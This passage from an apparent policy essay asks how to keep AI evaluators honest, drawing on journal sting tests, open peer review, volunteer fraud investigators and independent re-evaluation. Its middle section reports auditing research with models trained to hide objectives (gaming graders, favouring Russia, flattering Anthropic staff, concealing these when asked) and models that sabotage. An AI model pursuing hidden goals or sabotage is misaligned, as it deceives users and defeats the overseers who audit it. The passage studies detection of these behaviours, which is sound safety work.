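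A third of the journals on Beall's list appointed an obvious fraud, which supports using the list as a warning about the group. The list is a less helpful guide to any single journal, because the other two-thirds did not appoint her. Most of those never replied, perhaps out of caution or because nobody read the email.

The DOAJ does less well than its total of eight suggests. By March 2017 it had removed at least 39 of the 120 journals in the sample, many of them probably in its mass reapplication, including only two of the eight that had appointed Szust. The numbers are small, but they are not evidence that the DOAJ's new form identified the journals that failed this test.

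None of the 120 JCR journals sampled appointed her, but the true rate among JCR journals could be as high as 2.5%. Journals on the three lists also differ in age, prestige and many other ways, so the test can't show how much of the difference in appointment rates is due to author fees.

### Is it fair to deceive a journal?

The editors never agreed to take part, and some of the honest ones spent time writing kind replies explaining how a researcher becomes an editor. Journals had also criticised Bohannon for choosing particular targets and writing to them persistently. Sorokowski and colleagues got ethics board approval, sent no reminders, withheld the journals' names and withdrew Szust's applications afterwards.

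Nine journals replied when the researchers told them about the study. Six denied either that they had appointed Szust or that appointing her was wrong, and one of these persuaded the researchers to change its result to a rejection. Several criticised the study. At least 11 journals still listed Szust on their websites when the article appeared.

Withholding the names protected journals that might have made one careless mistake, but it also meant that journals faced no consequences for failing the test. Bohannon named the journals that accepted his paper, and a publishers' association expelled two of its members as a result. A regulator that wants planted cases to deter leniency would have to name the evaluators that failed, after giving them a chance to respond.

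Consent could remove most of the ethical objection to testing AI evaluators with planted cases. A licence could state that some of the models or records an evaluator examines will contain planted flaws, without identifying which ones. The evaluator would then have agreed to the deception in general, and the body that arranged the test could pay for the evaluator's time.

### Publishing the reviews

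Open peer review can mean publishing the reviewers' reports, revealing the reviewers' names, or both. According to *What is open peer review?*, journals often accept papers that reviewers still have doubts about, and published reports let readers consider those doubts for themselves.

*The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) found that, after allowing for wider trends, publishing reports had no significant effect on reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations or their speed. Editors have worried that reviewers would refuse to write for publication, or would be less critical. The study used 18,525 reviews from before and during a trial at the publisher Elsevier. The share of invited reviewers who agreed to review fell from 43.6% to 30.9%, but willingness was already declining, and it also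 fell at five similar journals outside the trial.

One of the researchers worked for Elsevier, though the result gave the company no obvious advantage. A bigger limitation is that the trial didn't measure whether reviewers caught more errors. *Survey on open peer review* calls the evidence on quality inconclusive and cites a 2010 study that found no improvement. The journals in the trial also published reports only for papers they accepted, so readers couldn't see what reviewers had said about rejected ones.

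Only 8.1% of reviewers in the trial agreed to reveal their names, and those who did were noticeably more positive about the papers. Aczel and colleagues note that signed reviews can expose conflicts of interest but may make reviewers less critical of powerful researchers. A junior tester who hopes to work for a developer has a similar reason for caution. It therefore makes sense for an AI evaluator to publish reports under the organisation's name and let individual testers stay anonymous.

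Open reports give outsiders something to inspect, even if they don't improve the reviewing. When Hindawi re-examined its papers, it looked for copied reviews as one sign of fraud. If the reviews had been public, outsiders could have searched them for copied text years earlier.

### Investigators nobody hired

People with no official role exposed much of the fraud that journals missed. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, inspected the images in 20,621 published papers by eye, and in 2016 she and two colleagues reported that 3.8% contained problematic figures. Others search for nonsensical phrases or impossible statistics and post what they find on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on a paper, anonymously if they wish.

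Most do this alongside a job. Bik left hers to investigate full time, and lives on donations, consulting and speaking fees. Some investigators have recently received larger sums. Open Philanthropy gave $900,000 to a project led by James Heathers, who wrote about Hindawi, to look for flawed medical research. Sholto David, a biologist who found suspect images in papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, received about $2.6 million when the institute paid $15 million to settle a case over its federal grants. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. Unlike the bounties discussed earlier, this one requires a settlement or a court judgment, so exaggerating a problem is less likely to pay.

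The legal risk can be far greater than the income. In 2023 Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor, sued Harvard and the three academics behind the blog Data Colada for $25 million after the bloggers questioned data in several of her papers. Supporters raised more than $300,000 for the bloggers' defence. A federal judge dismissed the defamation claims a year later, but an investigator without savings or prominent supporters might have withdrawn the accusations long before then.

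Volunteers could check AI evaluations too, but they need enough material to work from. A published paper includes its images and usually some of its data, whereas a system card may give one sentence about an outside evaluation. Volunteers would also need legal protection. The EU's Code of Practice includes a promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith, but the promise doesn't cover someone who accuses an evaluator of writing a lenient report.

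### Games with a planted flaw

AI researchers have begun to test auditors by planting faults in models. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed the automated graders in its training would reward, even when this didn't help the user. For example, it recommended bottled water too often. Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it.

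The three teams that succeeded could study the model's internal workings and search its training data, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it failed. One team's failure could be bad luck or lack of skill. But Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which repeated the game with AI agents as the auditors, also found that searching the training data and examining the model's internals were key to winning.

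The agents made it possible to repeat the game, because human auditors can't play again once they know the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

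With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22%. A technique meant to make models more honest reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

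This test is generous because an auditor gets ten guesses, and nine can be wrong without penalty. Every model also had a planted flaw, so the test would not penalize an auditor that always reported one. A licensing exam should also include sound models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test of this kind, in which a human auditor helped by an AI agent correctly separated three sabotaging models from two benign ones.

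### From finding a flaw to reporting it

Auditors in these games wanted to find the flaw and lost nothing by reporting it, so a high score shows competence. An evaluator that softened its reports for paying clients could score just as well.

To measure an evaluator's willingness to report bad news, the planted case would have to look like an ordinary paid job for a client that might not come back. A regulator couldn't easily invent such a client, because any evaluator would be suspicious of an unknown company with a frontier model, so a real developer would have to help. It could supply a version of its model with a planted flaw, or false records showing that a safety monitor had been off for a week. The records would be cheaper to make than a specially trained model, but the law would have to permit them.

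The developer might warn an evaluator it liked that a test was coming. The regulator could make this harder by choosing the flaw and the date and telling only a few people at the developer. Afterwards the developer would have to delete the altered model and correct the records, because leaving them in place might do more harm than leaving a fictitious editor on a journal's board.

If the final report didn't mention the planted flaw, the regulator could check the evaluator's working notes to help find out why. Leaving out a flaw recorded in the notes suggests leniency, or at least a judgement the evaluator should explain, but a flaw missing from the notes too may just have been hard to find. An evaluator shouldn't lose its licence over one failure, because an honest auditor that found 58% of planted flaws would miss three in a row about 7% of the time.

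Planted cases would also make it easier to run the randomised comparison suggested earlier, between evaluators that the developer chose and evaluators assigned to it. Researchers would already know which flaw an accurate report should mention, so no second team would have to repeat the tests. The comparison would still take years because there are so few evaluators. With only ten planted flaws in each group, a difference between seven reported and five reported could easily be due to chance.

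### Asking a second evaluator

Repeating an evaluation requires no deception. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. If an AI evaluator had misreported three test results, repeating a random fifth of its tests would include at least one of the three about 49% of the time. The second team would catch the error only if it could tell that the original result was wrong.

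That condition is hard to meet. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published benchmark results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 181 cases, several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

A model's score depends on settings such as the maximum answer length, so these differences are not evidence of dishonesty. At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing from 96.5% of the results, and results reported by developers were even less complete than those from third parties. Unless the first evaluator records its settings and keeps its logs, it can blame any disagreement with a second evaluator on different settings.

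A cheaper check would be to give a second evaluator the first one's evidence, but not its conclusions, and ask it to write its own. This could expose softened wording, but not tests the first evaluator chose not to run. Honest evaluators would also disagree sometimes, as peer reviewers do, so the regulator should look for an evaluator whose conclusions are repeatedly milder than those of others.

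The second evaluator needs to be independent of the first as well as the developer. Two organisations that regularly check each other's work each have a reason to be lenient with the other, and if both hope for contracts from the same developer, their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

### What a report should disclose

A reader who can't repeat an evaluation can at least ask about the conditions it was done under. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form covering who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed their work.

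They compared 20 reports on advanced models, some by developers and some by outside evaluators, with this list. Seven described the evaluators' access or resources. Only three gave details about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these mostly concerned people hired to provide a human score for comparison, not the evaluators. None specified what change to the model would make the findings out of date. The reports date from 2023 to early 2025, and some evaluators have since published more about their terms.

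Some evidence has to stay secret. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends withholding dangerous test material, methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and questions that developers could use to train future models. It suggests that evaluators give the public an account it can understand, give trusted bodies such as governments more sensitive detail, and give the developer the full findings it needs to fix the problem. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose any conflicts of interest.

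The facts that bear most directly on bias are rarely hazardous. They include who chose the evaluator, how much time it had, what it was paid and whether the developer could edit its report. Nobody could use these facts to build a weapon. A developer might consider them commercially sensitive, but it can't reasonably withhold them on safety grounds.

Disclosure relies on honesty, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be unable to verify a card's claims. A regulator could inspect a random sample of contracts. When findings are hazardous, a second reader with clearance could read the full report and state publicly whether the short version represents it fairly, as METR did with the redactions in Anthropic's risk report.

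### Who would run the checks, and who would pay

A regulator or accreditor is best placed to run planted tests, because it can require evaluators to take part and can act on the results. A compulsory levy on developers could pay for the tests, so that the accreditor wouldn't rely on fees from evaluators it might disqualify.

The models that Sheshadri and colleagues released with their benchmark could make an entrance exam in basic skill cheap, but evaluators can practise on public models, so the accreditor would need new, secret ones. Most of the benchmark's creators worked for Anthropic or were in its fellowship programme. Their expertise is useful, but a developer shouldn't set the exam for its own evaluators.

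Government institutes could carry out many of the second evaluations, because they have technical staff and don't need developers' fees. The *Best Practice* guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ten network members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Institutes in different countries could share the work, so that a government hoping to attract a developer's investment wouldn't be the only one checking that developer's evaluator. The guide covers how to run automated tests but not how to interpret the results, so the network would first have to agree on what counts as a lenient report.

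Evaluators can write their own disclosures at little cost, and a regulator could make them a condition of accepting the report. Outside investigators are harder to fund, because they would find it awkward to criticise a developer, evaluator or regulator that paid their salary. Foundations could instead contribute to a legal defence fund open to anyone who had published their evidence and given the evaluator a chance to reply. Several of the foundations likely to contribute already fund evaluators, so the fund's managers would have to decide whom to defend, without the donors' involvement.
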